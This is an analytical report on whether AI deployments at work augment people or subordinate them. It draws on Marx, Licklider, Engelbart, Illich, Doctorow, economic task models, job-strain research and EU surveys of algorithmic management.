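# How to Tell Whether an AI Deployment Augments People or Subordinates Them

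## What augmentation and subordination mean

An AI deployment is the use of an AI system by particular people, in a particular place and under particular rules, such as the use of a translation program in a law office or scheduling software in a hospital. A deployment augments the people who work with it when it makes them better able to do what they have set out to do. It subordinates them when it has them carry out, often step by step, what somebody else has decided. The two can look alike from outside because the same software may be used in both, and either may produce an output gain (a rise in the quantity or quality of what people produce per hour). Writers on machinery have argued over this contrast since the nineteenth century, and AI makes it pressing again because software now does much of the work of supervisors and advisers.

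### The terms

Agency is a person's capacity to form aims and bring about results by acting on them. A woman exercises agency when she decides to live nearer to her ailing father, finds a flat and moves there. Philosophers often start from a broader definition, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, where an agent is any being with the capacity to act. The narrower definition is more useful for AI deployments, because a person who follows instructions all day is clearly acting, but the results may not serve any of that person's own aims.

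Autonomy means directing one's life by one's own aims and reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) adds that these reasons must not be "the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". A recruit to a fraudulent sales scheme may sell with energy and skill, and so have plenty of agency, but he has little autonomy because his reasons for selling are lies the organisers told him. People also speak of autonomy at work in a narrower sense, meaning a say over how to do the job. This report calls that discretion.

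Augmentation is a change that leaves a person better able to pursue aims they have set or accepted. Live captions on a phone augment a deaf student by letting her follow the lectures she signed up for. The definition includes accepted aims because most paid work serves an aim that began with an employer or a client, and a nurse may sincerely take on a hospital's aims. Economists use "augmentation" more narrowly, for technology that makes labour more productive or more valuable.

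A person is subordinated when another party directs their activity, in person or through a system, and they have little power to refuse or change the direction. For example, a call-centre agent is subordinated if they must read out whatever sentence appears on the screen and lose pay for departing from it. Taking instructions is not enough to make someone subordinated in this sense, since nearly every employee does so.

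Algorithmic management is the use of software to do, wholly or partly, what managers do: allocate tasks, schedule, monitor, evaluate, reward and discipline. For example, a program might draw up a shop's weekly rota from sales forecasts and text the staff their shifts. The definition follows the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, which surveyed more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Because the definition covers a wide range of software, the survey asked about tools that instruct workers separately from tools that monitor them. Algorithmic management need not subordinate anyone. If the shop's staff can swap shifts freely and send a bad rota back, the program has done little more than take over one of the manager's chores.

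### From the factory to the reverse centaur

The best-known early statement of the contrast is in the chapter on machinery in Marx's *Capital Volume One*. Marx compared the factory with handicraft and with what he called manufacture, workshop production in which workers with hand tools divided a job among themselves. In those older forms, he wrote, the workman makes use of a tool, while in the factory "the machine makes use of him". A worker starts the movement of a hand tool but has to follow the movement of a powered machine. On Marx's account, the owner can therefore replace one worker with another at any moment without stopping production. He also argued that young people learn machine work quickly, so their skill gives them little to bargain with, and that the thinking workers once did at the bench moves into the design of the plant, which puts it under the owner's control.

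Marx called this an inversion, but he did not blame the machine for it. He held that machinery by itself shortens hours and lightens labour, but lengthens hours and intensifies labour when capital employs it. Writing about the Luddite machine-breaking, he said it took workers "both time and experience" to distinguish machinery from its employment by capital. If he was right, nobody can tell whether a machine augments or subordinates people by inspecting the machine alone.

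Licklider (1960) was more hopeful. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. In 1957 he had tried to keep a record of his own working hours. About 85 per cent of what he counted as thinking time went on tasks that put him in a position to think, such as finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. Once he spent several hours making the results of six experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that this was a sample of one. But he also noticed that his choice of problems had depended more on whether the clerical work was feasible than on whether he was intellectually capable of solving them. This bears directly on agency, because a machine that took over the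 clerical work would widen his choice of aims as well as help him reach them faster.

The same paper describes the opposite arrangement. Licklider observed that in some large computer-centred systems, automation had replaced most of the operators, and the few who remained were "there more to help than to be helped". They mainly did what the engineers had found infeasible to automate. Licklider suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines" and denied that they were partnerships. He granted that people build every system to help someone, but that person might be outside the system. Anyone asking whether a system helps people therefore needs to say which people. Even in the partnership he favoured, Licklider did not promise that the division of labour would last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

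*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) made augmentation the name of a research programme. It defines augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, gain comprehension that suits their particular needs, and derive solutions. Engelbart, an engineer at the research institute SRI, named four means by which a culture extends what people can do: artifacts, language, methodology and training. He wanted to improve the whole system, made up of a trained person and the artifacts, language and methodology they use. His example is an architect designing a building on a steep hillside with the help of a computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk". The architect enters walls and floors on a screen, adjusts the building's position, and asks whether glare from the windows could blind a driver on the road above. The computer calculates that one window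 will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

Engelbart's definition of augmentation doesn't require the user to be in charge, although the architect in his illustration is. A firm could give architects the same workstation, dictate every dimension and dismiss anyone who moved a wall in the design, and the architects would still solve complex problems faster and better. The definition covers gains in capability, but not who chooses the problem or who may refuse it.

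They were the central matters for the social critic Ivan Illich. Illich (1973), in *Tools for Conviviality*, argued that people can put scientific discoveries to at least two opposite uses. One centralises power and makes people into accessories of bureaucracies or machines. The other enlarges "each person's competence, control, and initiative", up to the point where other people's equal claims begin. Illich called tools of the second sort convivial, and he counted as tools not only drills and telephones but also factories, school systems and codes of rules. A tool is convivial to the extent that it meets these conditions:

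- anybody can use it easily, as often or as seldom as they like;
- it serves a purpose that the user has chosen;
- one person's use does not prevent another's;
- the user needs no certificate;
- its existence puts nobody under an obligation to use it.

He did not judge a tool by its sophistication. His favourite example was the telephone, because anyone with a coin could call anyone they liked and no official could decide what they talked about.

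Illich disagreed with Marx about what causes the harm. He thought some tools, such as motorway networks and compulsory schooling, do harm whoever owns them, even a workers' commune. He also thought a helpful institution could become harmful by growing. Motor transport saved people time at first, but past a certain point it created distances that took up more of society's time than the vehicles saved. Illich's conditions are demanding, and few workplace systems would meet the last of them. He knew this, and offered them as guidelines for judging a society's tools as a whole, without requiring every tool to meet them.

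The current names for the contrast come from the science-fiction writer and technology critic Cory Doctorow's book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (June 2026). Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI* gives his definitions: a centaur is a person whom a machine assists, and a reverse centaur is a human "conscripted into acting as an assistant to a machine". Doctorow is a centaur in his own car, which warns him when he drifts out of his lane and lets him switch the warning off. Amazon delivery van drivers are reverse centaurs. They must sign into at least nine apps, and AI tools continuously score their driving. The Washington Monthly review of the book explains that they have jobs only because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door. Licklider described his leftover operators in much the same way, and Illich thought that a jet needed its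 pilot "for lack of a better computer".

A hospital example shows that whether AI augments or subordinates people may depend little on the software. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a lecture drawn from the book's manuscript, Doctorow imagines radiologists who read about 100 X-rays a day. One hospital buys an AI tool to give a second opinion and asks the radiologists to look again whenever it flags a tumour they may have missed, even if they then read only 98. Another dismisses nine radiologists in ten, and the rest approve the machine's diagnoses at the machine's pace and take the blame for its mistakes. Judged by X-rays per radiologist, the second hospital would look better. Doctorow also claims that AI cannot do the jobs its makers offer to replace, but the distinction does not depend on that claim, because a radiologist could be a reverse centaur even to a machine that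 was nearly always right.

In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow (2025) distinguishes augmentation from subordination by who chooses when and how to use the AI. Centaurs make that choice themselves, even if they choose badly. This distinction works well for the lane warning and the van, but less well for another of Doctorow's examples, a freelance writer who put his name to a newspaper's summer reading list full of books that a chatbot had invented. Nobody knows whether his boss had told him to use AI, but he had taken on almost all of a 64-page supplement, work that Doctorow reckons would once have occupied dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. He may have been formally free not to use the chatbot, but he could not have met the deadline without it. The absence of an order to use AI is therefore not enough to show that a worker had a choice.

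### Three cases, and three ways to answer

Three invented cases, each typical of its kind, will recur.

A warehouse picker wears a headset while collecting goods for dispatch. A synthetic voice reads out an aisle, a shelf and a quantity. The picker reads back a code to confirm the spot, takes the items, and hears the next location. The software sets the order of the picks and times each one, and a supervisor sees the picker's rate. New pickers reach full speed within days and make few mistakes.

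A courier gets meal delivery orders through a company's app. He logs on when he likes and may decline an order. The company sets the fee for each delivery, uses software to decide which orders to offer him, and can close his account. Whether such a company is managing labour or just arranging a commercial transaction is still legally disputed. Tech Policy Press' *The ILO Debate on Algorithmic Management Will Define Worker Rights* describes how this question divided governments and employers at the International Labour Conference, the annual meeting of the United Nations' labour agency, in June 2025.

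Finally, a woman who has fallen out with her brother over the care of their mother asks a chatbot what to do. It suggests writing to him and drafts the message. She changes a few words and sends it. She has no boss, nobody times her, and she can close the window whenever she wants. If anything is wrong here, it is that the message may express the chatbot's judgement rather than hers, and that her own judgement may weaken if she asks every time.

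Augmentation and subordination could be related in three ways. They may differ in kind, as suggested by Marx's inversion, in which either the worker or the machine starts the movement and an observer only has to find out which. They may instead be two ends of one scale. Illich wrote of the "degree" to which people master their tools or are mastered by them, and on that view whatever moves a deployment towards one end moves it away from the other. Or a deployment may do both to the same person at once. The picker might tire less, make fewer errors and earn a bonus she wants, all because of the headset that leaves her no say over her next step. Proof that the headset augments her would then not rule out that it also subordinates her, so an investigator would have to look for each separately.

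Whichever answer is right, an investigator needs something more definite to check than the two definitions. Five tests supply it:

- Discretion: how far a person decides which tasks to do, by what method, in what order and at what pace.
- Contestability: whether a person can refuse, challenge or leave without a penalty that makes the right empty.
- Range of options: how many worthwhile things a person can actually do or be, inside and outside the deployment.
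- Unaided performance: what a person can do, and judge, without the system.
- Endorsement: whether a person would stand by their choices, and by the influences on them, after informed reflection.

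## Augmentation in economics: output, expertise and wages

Economists have an exact definition of augmentation. If it separated the deployments that help people from those that direct them, nobody would need five tests. The definition starts from a production function, a formula for the output that an economy gets from its inputs:

Y = F(A_L·L, A_K·K)

Y is output, L is hours of labour, and K is the quantity of machines, software and other capital. A_L and A_K measure how productive the labour and capital are. A labour-augmenting technology raises A_L. If A_L doubles, 50 workers count for as much in production as 100 did before. A capital-augmenting technology raises A_K.

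Augmentation in this sense does not guarantee higher pay. In a competitive market, the hourly wage equals what one more hour of work adds to output. When A_L rises, each hour supplies more effective labour, but effective labour also becomes more plentiful relative to capital, so each unit adds less to output. If the amount of capital stays fixed, a 1 per cent rise in A_L changes the wage by 1 − s_K/σ per cent, where s_K is capital's share of income and σ (the elasticity of substitution) measures how easily firms can swap labour for capital. If capital receives 40 per cent of income, the wage rises by half a per cent when σ is 0.8 but falls by a third of a per cent when σ is 0.3.

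The formula can represent a welding robot only as a rise in A_K, and a rise in A_K always raises wages in the formula. But a welding robot can also put a welder out of work. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, therefore start from the separate tasks that have to be done.

### Work as a set of tasks

In their task model, making a smartphone involves tasks such as design, chip-making, assembly, quality control and marketing. For each task, a firm uses workers or a machine, whichever costs less. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, while other inventions create new tasks. Labour-augmenting technology, in its realistic form, makes workers better at the tasks they keep, as a lighter, sturdier hammer does for a carpenter.

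The simplest version of the model assumes that groups of workers do not compete for each other's tasks. When automation arrives, the wage of an affected group changes by

(1/λ) × (growth in total output − share of the group's tasks lost)

where λ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Growth in output raises the demand for everyone's work. The loss of tasks pushes the other way, because it crowds the group into fewer activities. If the machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, output hardly grows and the group's wage falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo have a name for this, "so-so automation".

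For labour-augmenting technology, the change in the group's wage is

(1/λ) × (growth in total output − (1 − λ) × the group's productivity gain)

The paper treats a λ below 1 as the realistic case because tasks complement one another. A factory that makes twice as many screens does not automatically make twice as many phones. The group's productivity gain then pushes its wage down, because it produces more of its task than the economy can readily use and the price of the task drops. Most of the benefit goes to other workers, whose tasks have become relatively scarce. New tasks avoid this glut because workers can spread their hours over more activities.

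*Tasks at work* tests these predictions on 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, while 10 per cent more new tasks were associated with 8.5 per cent higher relative wages. Labour-augmenting technology explained very little of the change in relative wages. The estimates compare groups with one another, so they cannot show by themselves whether wages rose or fell overall, but they support the paper's warning against using "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for anything that works alongside people.

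### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, apply the task model to AI. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. By expertise they mean the specific know-how a task requires, which has market value only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. For example, school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn the guard's job in three days, while a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

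The paper sorts technologies into five categories, with examples mostly from electrical work. The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay.

| Category | Example | Output per hour | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Rises | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Rises | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
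| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Rises | Falls | Falls | No |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Rises | Rises | Rises | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | Device that reads blood oxygen through the skin | Rises | Up for entrants, often down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |

Output per hour rises in every row, so an output gain cannot tell an observer which row a technology belongs in.

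The first two rows are ambiguous because prices can change. A self-employed installer might fit 10 sockets an hour at $6 each and earn $60. An electric stripper doubles the rate to 20. Rivals buy the same tool, installation becomes plentiful, and the price falls by 60 per cent, to $2.40. The installer now earns 20 × $2.40 = $48 an hour, 20 per cent less than before. If the price had fallen by only 40 per cent, to $3.60, the installer would have earned $72. How far the price falls depends on how many more sockets customers want as they get cheaper, which the installer can't control.

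Automation can do more lasting damage, because it may make people's expertise worthless. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but struck in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened the storytelling skill that studios pay them for. Expertise-levelling technology leaves the task with people but lets less expert people do it. With the blood-oxygen device, a medical technician can take a reading that used to require someone to draw the blood, a laboratory to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret it. The technician gains, while the others' skills become less scarce. AI often seems to have this effect, since novices gained most in the customer-support study described in Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*.

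New tasks are the only category that the authors call unambiguously pro-worker. Fibre-optic cabling, for example, required knowledge that no electrician had needed before. It therefore raised demand for labour and gave market value to a new kind of expertise, without taking over anyone's existing tasks. The authors cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

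"Unambiguously" needs some qualification, and the authors supply part of it. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehousing and delivery. Picking goods in such a warehouse was arguably a new occupation, but anyone could learn it quickly, so the pay was low. The same applies to the picker with the headset, who reaches full speed within days. Ride-hailing is even harder to classify. *Tasks at work* lists driving and delivery for platforms among the new tasks that technology has created, but Acemoglu and colleagues argue that ride-hailing is not pro-worker, because drivers no longer need to know a city's streets. Between 2000 and 2018, the average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the economy-wide average.

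New tasks help workers only as long as people do them better or more cheaply than machines. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) consider a future in which that is no longer true and human expertise loses its economic value.

### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the categories with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft maintenance. About 161,000 technicians did this work in the United States in 2024, for median pay of $79,000. They need vocational training and must pass federal exams before working unsupervised.

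The Aviation Maintenance Automator is for "any kid with a screwdriver". It uses cameras, microphones and heat sensors on an uncertified worker's hard hat to follow the work and guide the worker through each inspection and repair. Its developers hope eventually to replace the worker with a robot. The authors expect technicians' pay to fall even if the robot never arrives, because no airline would pay for training that the job no longer requires. They expect this even if airlines hire more technicians because each one gets more done. They classify the Automator as pure automation, but grant that passengers may get cheaper tickets, pilots spend less time on the ground, and people from worse-paid jobs can enter the trade.

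The second tool, the Aviation Maintenance Technician (AMT) Assistant, needs a trained user. The technician uploads photographs, diagnostic data and field notes. The Assistant asks questions, recommends tests and procedures, advises on regulations, completes the paperwork and forecasts when the plane will fly again. It also generates practice cases. The tool is partly task-creating, because technicians can take on rare faults they could not have diagnosed before. It is also expertise-levelling, because novice technicians can handle repairs that airlines used to reserve for veterans. The paper places it "much closer" to pro-worker AI but warns that experienced technicians may face new competition.

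AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft. They practise on virtual vehicles, then get live support when they move to real ones. Because hardly anyone does this work yet, the trainees take no one's job and make no one's skills less scarce. This is the only one of the three cases that the authors call unequivocally pro-worker, and they admit that such cases may be rare. They also expect that the trainees will eventually become incumbents, who may resent a Liftoff II that trains their rivals faster. This worries the authors less, because most people dislike competition and no technology can change that.

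### Scarcity, schooling and foresight

The economist Joshua Gans criticized the paper on his blog. He points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that expands workers' capabilities will tend to lower the price of the expertise it spreads. A definition that requires both wider capabilities and more valuable expertise therefore seems paradoxical to him.

The conflict is real if demand stays the same, but prices depend on demand as well as supply, and new tasks raise demand. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008. By 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. The capability had become far more common but still commanded a high price, because firms' need for it had grown faster than the number of people who had it. The definition is therefore consistent, though few technologies will satisfy it, as its authors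 acknowledge by calling it demanding.

Gans's other main objection is that education also levels expertise, yet people don't conclude that schools are bad for workers. As a teacher, he gives people skills that others already have. When few people could read, those who could did well, and mass schooling ended their advantage.

Nor do Acemoglu and colleagues. They call levelling ambiguous, meaning that some workers gain and others lose, and they say explicitly that a technology can fail their definition and still be socially desirable. Autor, one of the colleagues, had earlier described levelling as AI's great promise in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), where he wanted AI to extend expertise to more workers. Mass literacy did remove the wage premium of the literate few, so the analysis applies to schools as well as to oxygen readers. But Gans is right about the label,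 because most people would expect "pro-worker" to cover universal education. The comparison also leaves out a difference that does not show up in wages. Pupils keep the skill they learn at school, whereas a medical technician who loses the device can no longer read a patient's oxygen level.

Gans also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which category a tool will fall into. The authors expect software that helps teachers group pupils and plan lessons to call for new expertise, but he says it might instead let more people teach. The authors themselves say that the effect of an AI search tool at the US patent office depends on how examiners use it. It saves labour if they use it only to work faster, but raises the value of their judgement if they use it to make deeper comparisons between inventions. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute,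 a free-market think tank, concludes that governments should not try to pick which kinds of AI to favour. It argues that higher productivity will eventually raise wages. Wages did rise after the Industrial Revolution, but British handloom weavers' earnings first fell by two-thirds, and the recovery came largely through new occupations on the railways, in new industries and in offices.

### Automation aimed at workers' rents

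Gans wants economists to show what the market gets wrong before governments steer technology. With fossil fuels, the problem was that polluters did not pay for the damage they caused. One candidate for AI is a problem Acemoglu describes in a later paper, reported in ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026). In his account, technology companies build automation tools because they think businesses want them, and businesses plan for automation because they expect nothing else to be on offer.

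A more precise answer concerns rents, meaning the part of a worker's wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Rents can come from union bargaining, licensing rules, or an employer who pays extra to keep staff loyal and diligent. Extra pay for danger or a scarce skill isn't rent.

Suppose a worker costs a firm $40 an hour, and the worker's best alternative job would pay $25 for work worth $25. A machine can do the same task for $30, so the firm saves $10 an hour by installing it. But the economy now spends $30 on the machine to free labour that produces only $25 elsewhere, so total output, net of the machine's cost, falls by $5. The worker loses $15, of which $10 goes to the firm and $5 is the fall in output. If the wage had been $25, the firm would have kept the worker. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that firms may choose technology that reduces total output, as long as managers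 and shareholders gain more than the amount by which output falls.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimate how automation's targeting of rents, or pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, has affected wages and productivity in the United States. If automation targets rents, the better-paid members of an exposed group should lose most. The largest wage losses did fall between the 70th and 95th percentiles of each group. They also looked for jobs that pay rents, using signs such as low quit rates, since people seldom leave such jobs. Exposed groups had moved out of these jobs, which had paid on average about 35 per cent more than the workers' alternatives. They estimate that between 1980 and 2016 the cost savings from automation would have raised productivity by 3 per cent, but the targeting of rents cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain.

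If the better-paid workers were more skilled, their premium may not have been a rent, and replacing them saved real resources. The paper checks its results against several measures of rent, but it infers the targeting from patterns in wages and jobs and does not observe managers' reasons. Its data also end before today's AI systems existed. Even so, it provides the kind of mispricing Gans asked for, because the firm responds to a wage higher than what the worker's time is worth elsewhere.

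Rents also affect subordination. A worker whose union has won good terms has more to lose by leaving, but may also have some power to refuse an order or bargain over it. If a manager automates that worker's tasks, the worker loses both the rent and the bargaining power.

### Who directs the work

Acemoglu and colleagues state in an endnote that they are concerned only with the market value of expertise. Johnson told MIT's Sloan business school that people's expertise becomes more valuable, "and you pay them more as a result". Neither the production function nor the task model includes a term for who decides how the work should proceed, and Engelbart's definition of augmentation also leaves this out. If a union contract kept aircraft technicians' pay at $79,000 after the Automator arrived, it would prevent their loss of earnings, but they would still spend the day as the system's eyes and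 hands. The woman who asks a chatbot about her brother has no wage, so the framework does not apply to her.

The authors still clearly care about control. When asked for the opposite of pro-worker technology, they name workplace surveillance, which is not one of their five categories. One of their examples is the call-centre company Teleperformance, which used cameras in the homes of staff in Colombia. The software logged workers as idle if they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sent a screenshot to a manager if it detected them eating at the desk. The authors object partly to the fear and coercion that such monitoring can cause. They also argue that surveillance, like automation, can cut workers' share of profits, because a manager who can watch everyone has less need to motivate them by being generous.

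Control also plays a part in their favourable examples. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers counts as pro-worker partly because engineers can change its recommendations and are not "subserviently following instructions". Teachers may also depart from the lesson-planning tool's advice. But the definition of pro-worker technology doesn't require this control, since any tool that raises the value of the user's expertise would satisfy it. The definition also covers a voice tool for delivery couriers with impaired hearing, which has nothing to do with who gives the orders.

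The difficulty is clearest when the authors compare two phone apps for low-paid workers. Empowerment Companion helps cleaners, many of them disabled, by turning work orders into prompts, repeating these when asked and showing how to remove a stubborn stain. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The authors guess that the technology is much the same and attribute the difference to intention, since Empowerment Companion's makers wanted to support workers' autonomy while Flex appears to serve central control. But Empowerment Companion also uses computer vision to check whether a cleaner has met the contract's specifications, and sends them back if not. A cleaner cannot inspect the designers' intentions, and an employer who buys the app need not share them. The authors do not know whether employers will find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion as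 Amazon uses Flex. To tell whether the app supports or controls a cleaner, an investigator would have to see what happens when the cleaner ignores a prompt.

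## Discretion: who decides the task, the method and the pace

Discretion is about the decisions that a worker's job leaves to her before any conflict arises. Suppose an app tells a cleaner to mop the corridor, but she thinks the stairwell is dirtier. If she may start with the stairwell, she has some discretion. The consequences she would face for defying an instruction are a matter of contestability.

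### The parts of discretion

A job can leave people one kind of decision and deny them another. Besides task, method, order and pace, surveys usually ask about breaks and hours:

- Task: a solicitor with her own practice can turn down a divorce case, while a trainee at a large firm takes the files she gets.
- Method: one cook seasons by taste, and another weighs out what the chain's recipe card prescribes.
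- Order: a plumber with six calls to make may start with the nearest house or the worst leak.
- Pace: a potter can slow down for a difficult handle, but someone on an assembly line has only until the next item arrives.
- Breaks: a translator gets up when her back hurts, and a bus driver waits for the terminus.
- Hours: some shop assistants choose their shifts, and others read them off a rota.

The warehouse picker with the headset decides little beyond how to bend and lift. A ward nurse whose rota comes from a scheduling program can't choose her hours, but she still decides which patient to see first and how to calm him. Both work under algorithmic management, so you can learn little from that label about how much a worker decides. Counting decisions isn't enough either, because the picker would gain hardly anything from choosing which of two identical boxes to lift first.

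Haier, a Chinese appliance maker, lets employees set their own performance benchmarks, but only above the minimum targets that an algorithm sets, according to *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), an article from the Technical University of Munich. The article commends IBM for telling staff that managers may override an algorithm's recommendations on pay. This preserves the managers' discretion but gives employees no more say over their own pay than before.

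People also hand decisions over willingly. A driver on holiday who follows a satnav has only delegated the choice of route, because she can take it back at the next junction. But a delivery driver loses that choice if her score drops whenever she leaves the suggested route. More discretion does not always improve the work. A warehouse picker in her first week may be glad of spoken instructions, but by her eighth month she may know a quicker way round the shelves and have no chance to use it.

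### Demands, control and job strain

The best-known theory of why discretion matters to health is the demand-control model, published by the American sociologist Robert Karasek in 1979. Demands are the amount, speed and difficulty of the work. Control, which Karasek also called decision latitude, combines authority over decisions with the chance to use one's skills. The model predicts that people suffer most when demands are high and control is low, a combination called job strain.

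Demands and control combine to give four kinds of job. A warehouse picker in the week before Christmas has high demands and little control, so her job is high-strain. A surgeon has high demands but wide control. Karasek called such jobs active and expected people to learn and develop in them. A night watchman who must stay at his post has few demands and little control, so his job is passive. A piano tuner with a half-empty diary has few demands and plenty of control, so his job is low-strain.

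Control helps because it lets people manage the demands on them. The surgeon can postpone a routine operation when an emergency arrives, whereas the picker can only go faster. Karasek concluded that employers could reduce strain by giving workers more control without changing demands, and so probably without changing output. Two programs that raise output equally can therefore affect workers quite differently. Speeding up the work adds to strain by raising demands, and a program that also fixes the order and method of the work adds to it further by reducing control.

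Researchers measure both dimensions with questionnaires. Respondents say how far they agree, for example, that their job requires them to work very fast, or that they have a lot of say about what happens in it. Researchers turn the answers into two scores and often count people as strained if they score above the median on demands and below it on control. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, defines job strain more broadly in *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), as demands that exceed resources. Resources include organisational support and the use of skills as well as autonomy, so someone who chose all her own methods could still count as strained if nobody helped her. Results about strain therefore only partly reflect discretion, and they are more informative alongside answers about who sets the order or pace of work.

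### Involvement without decision

A person may be indispensable to a process and still decide very little in it. Suppose an insurer's AI drafts decisions on claims, and a human must approve each one. The reviewer has to clear 300 an hour, so she has 12 seconds for each. She is "in the loop", the usual phrase for someone who must act before an automated process can continue. But she can't read a claim file in 12 seconds, so she approves nearly every draft, including those she would have rejected after a proper reading. If she had ten claims an hour, the full file and the power to send a draft back, her approval would be her own decision.

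You can't distinguish these situations by the approval rate alone, since a careful reviewer will also approve nearly everything if the drafts are good. A better test would be to slip in some drafts with known errors and count how many she catches.

This difference matters for the most detailed attempt so far to put human agency in work with AI on a scale. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, propose a Human Agency Scale for tasks that people do on computers. An AI agent, in their sense, is a program that plans and carries out a task with software tools on someone's behalf. The scale has five levels:

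- H1: the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best.
- H3: person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues regard H1 and H2 as suited to automation and H3 to H5 as suited to augmentation. Between January and May 2025, they had 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rate tasks from their own jobs, using 844 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They recruited the workers through LinkedIn and the online marketplaces Prolific and Upwork. Each worker first talked through their work in a recorded mini-interview, then considered matters such as job loss and enjoyment before rating the tasks. A group of 52 AI experts rated what the technology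 could do at the time, with at least two experts rating each task.

On 46.1 per cent of the tasks, workers on average leaned towards letting AI do the whole task, and their most common reason was to free time for more valuable work. H3, the equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts did on 47.5 per cent of tasks, the same level on 26.9 per cent, and less on the remaining quarter. The experts' ratings are already out of date, because AI agents have become far more capable since early 2025.

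The scale has a deeper problem, which better AI does not fix. Shao and colleagues describe the ratings as the levels workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who wanted to be rid of a task but thought AI would do it badly should have answered H5. The ratings therefore measure how much human involvement workers consider necessary, which is useful to someone designing an agent, but not who decides what during that involvement.

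The insurance reviewer would score high because her firm's process cannot continue without her. Her work fits H4 or H5 and counts as suitable for augmentation, even though she spends only 12 seconds on each claim. An office worker who tells an agent to file her travel expenses every month and never thinks about them again scores H1, although the arrangement was her own idea and she can end it at any time. Shao and colleagues say that higher levels are not inherently better, but a scale that ranks the reviewer above the office worker measures involvement rather than agency, which depends on whether a person's own judgement can change the result.

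In the recorded interviews, 28 per cent of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings when they described how they might use AI. Of these, 45 per cent distrusted the AI's accuracy or reliability, and 16.3 per cent, or about one in twenty of all participants, worried about the absence of human qualities, which included the wish to keep control of creative work and decisions. People in the arts, design and media favoured automation for only 17.1 per cent of their tasks. One of them wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation." This worker was willing to give up the administrative steps but wanted to keep the decisions about content.

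### What AIM-WORK found

The largest survey of software used to manage people is AIM-WORK, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in late 2024 and early 2025. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of mobile numbers and reached 70,316 people across all 27 EU states. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) presents the main results.

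The interviewers asked about eight things managers typically do that automatic systems may now do with little or no human input. Twenty-four per cent of workers said that a system allocates their shifts, and 21 per cent that it allocates their tasks. Only 10 per cent receive automated instructions they must follow, and 5 per cent have their speed of work set automatically. The other four practices concern evaluation: points or prizes (13 per cent), rankings against colleagues (12 per cent), shifts cancelled after a poor score (7 per cent) and work allocated by customer ratings (4 per cent).

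In these figures, software draws up rotas much more often than it gives instructions or sets the speed of work. In most jobs with shifts, a manager drew up the rota before any program did, so automating it may have taken a decision from the manager and none from the staff. Automating instructions and speed is more likely to reduce workers' discretion, because workers more often used to decide those for themselves.

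Other counts give different totals because they define the practice differently. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) puts workers' exposure at 42.3 per cent and projects that it will reach 55.5 per cent in the medium term. Euronews (2025) reported on a study for the Commission which found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate managers' decisions. The OECD also counted tools, in its survey of firms. These counts show how common the software is, but the people who work under it can better report how much it leaves them to decide.

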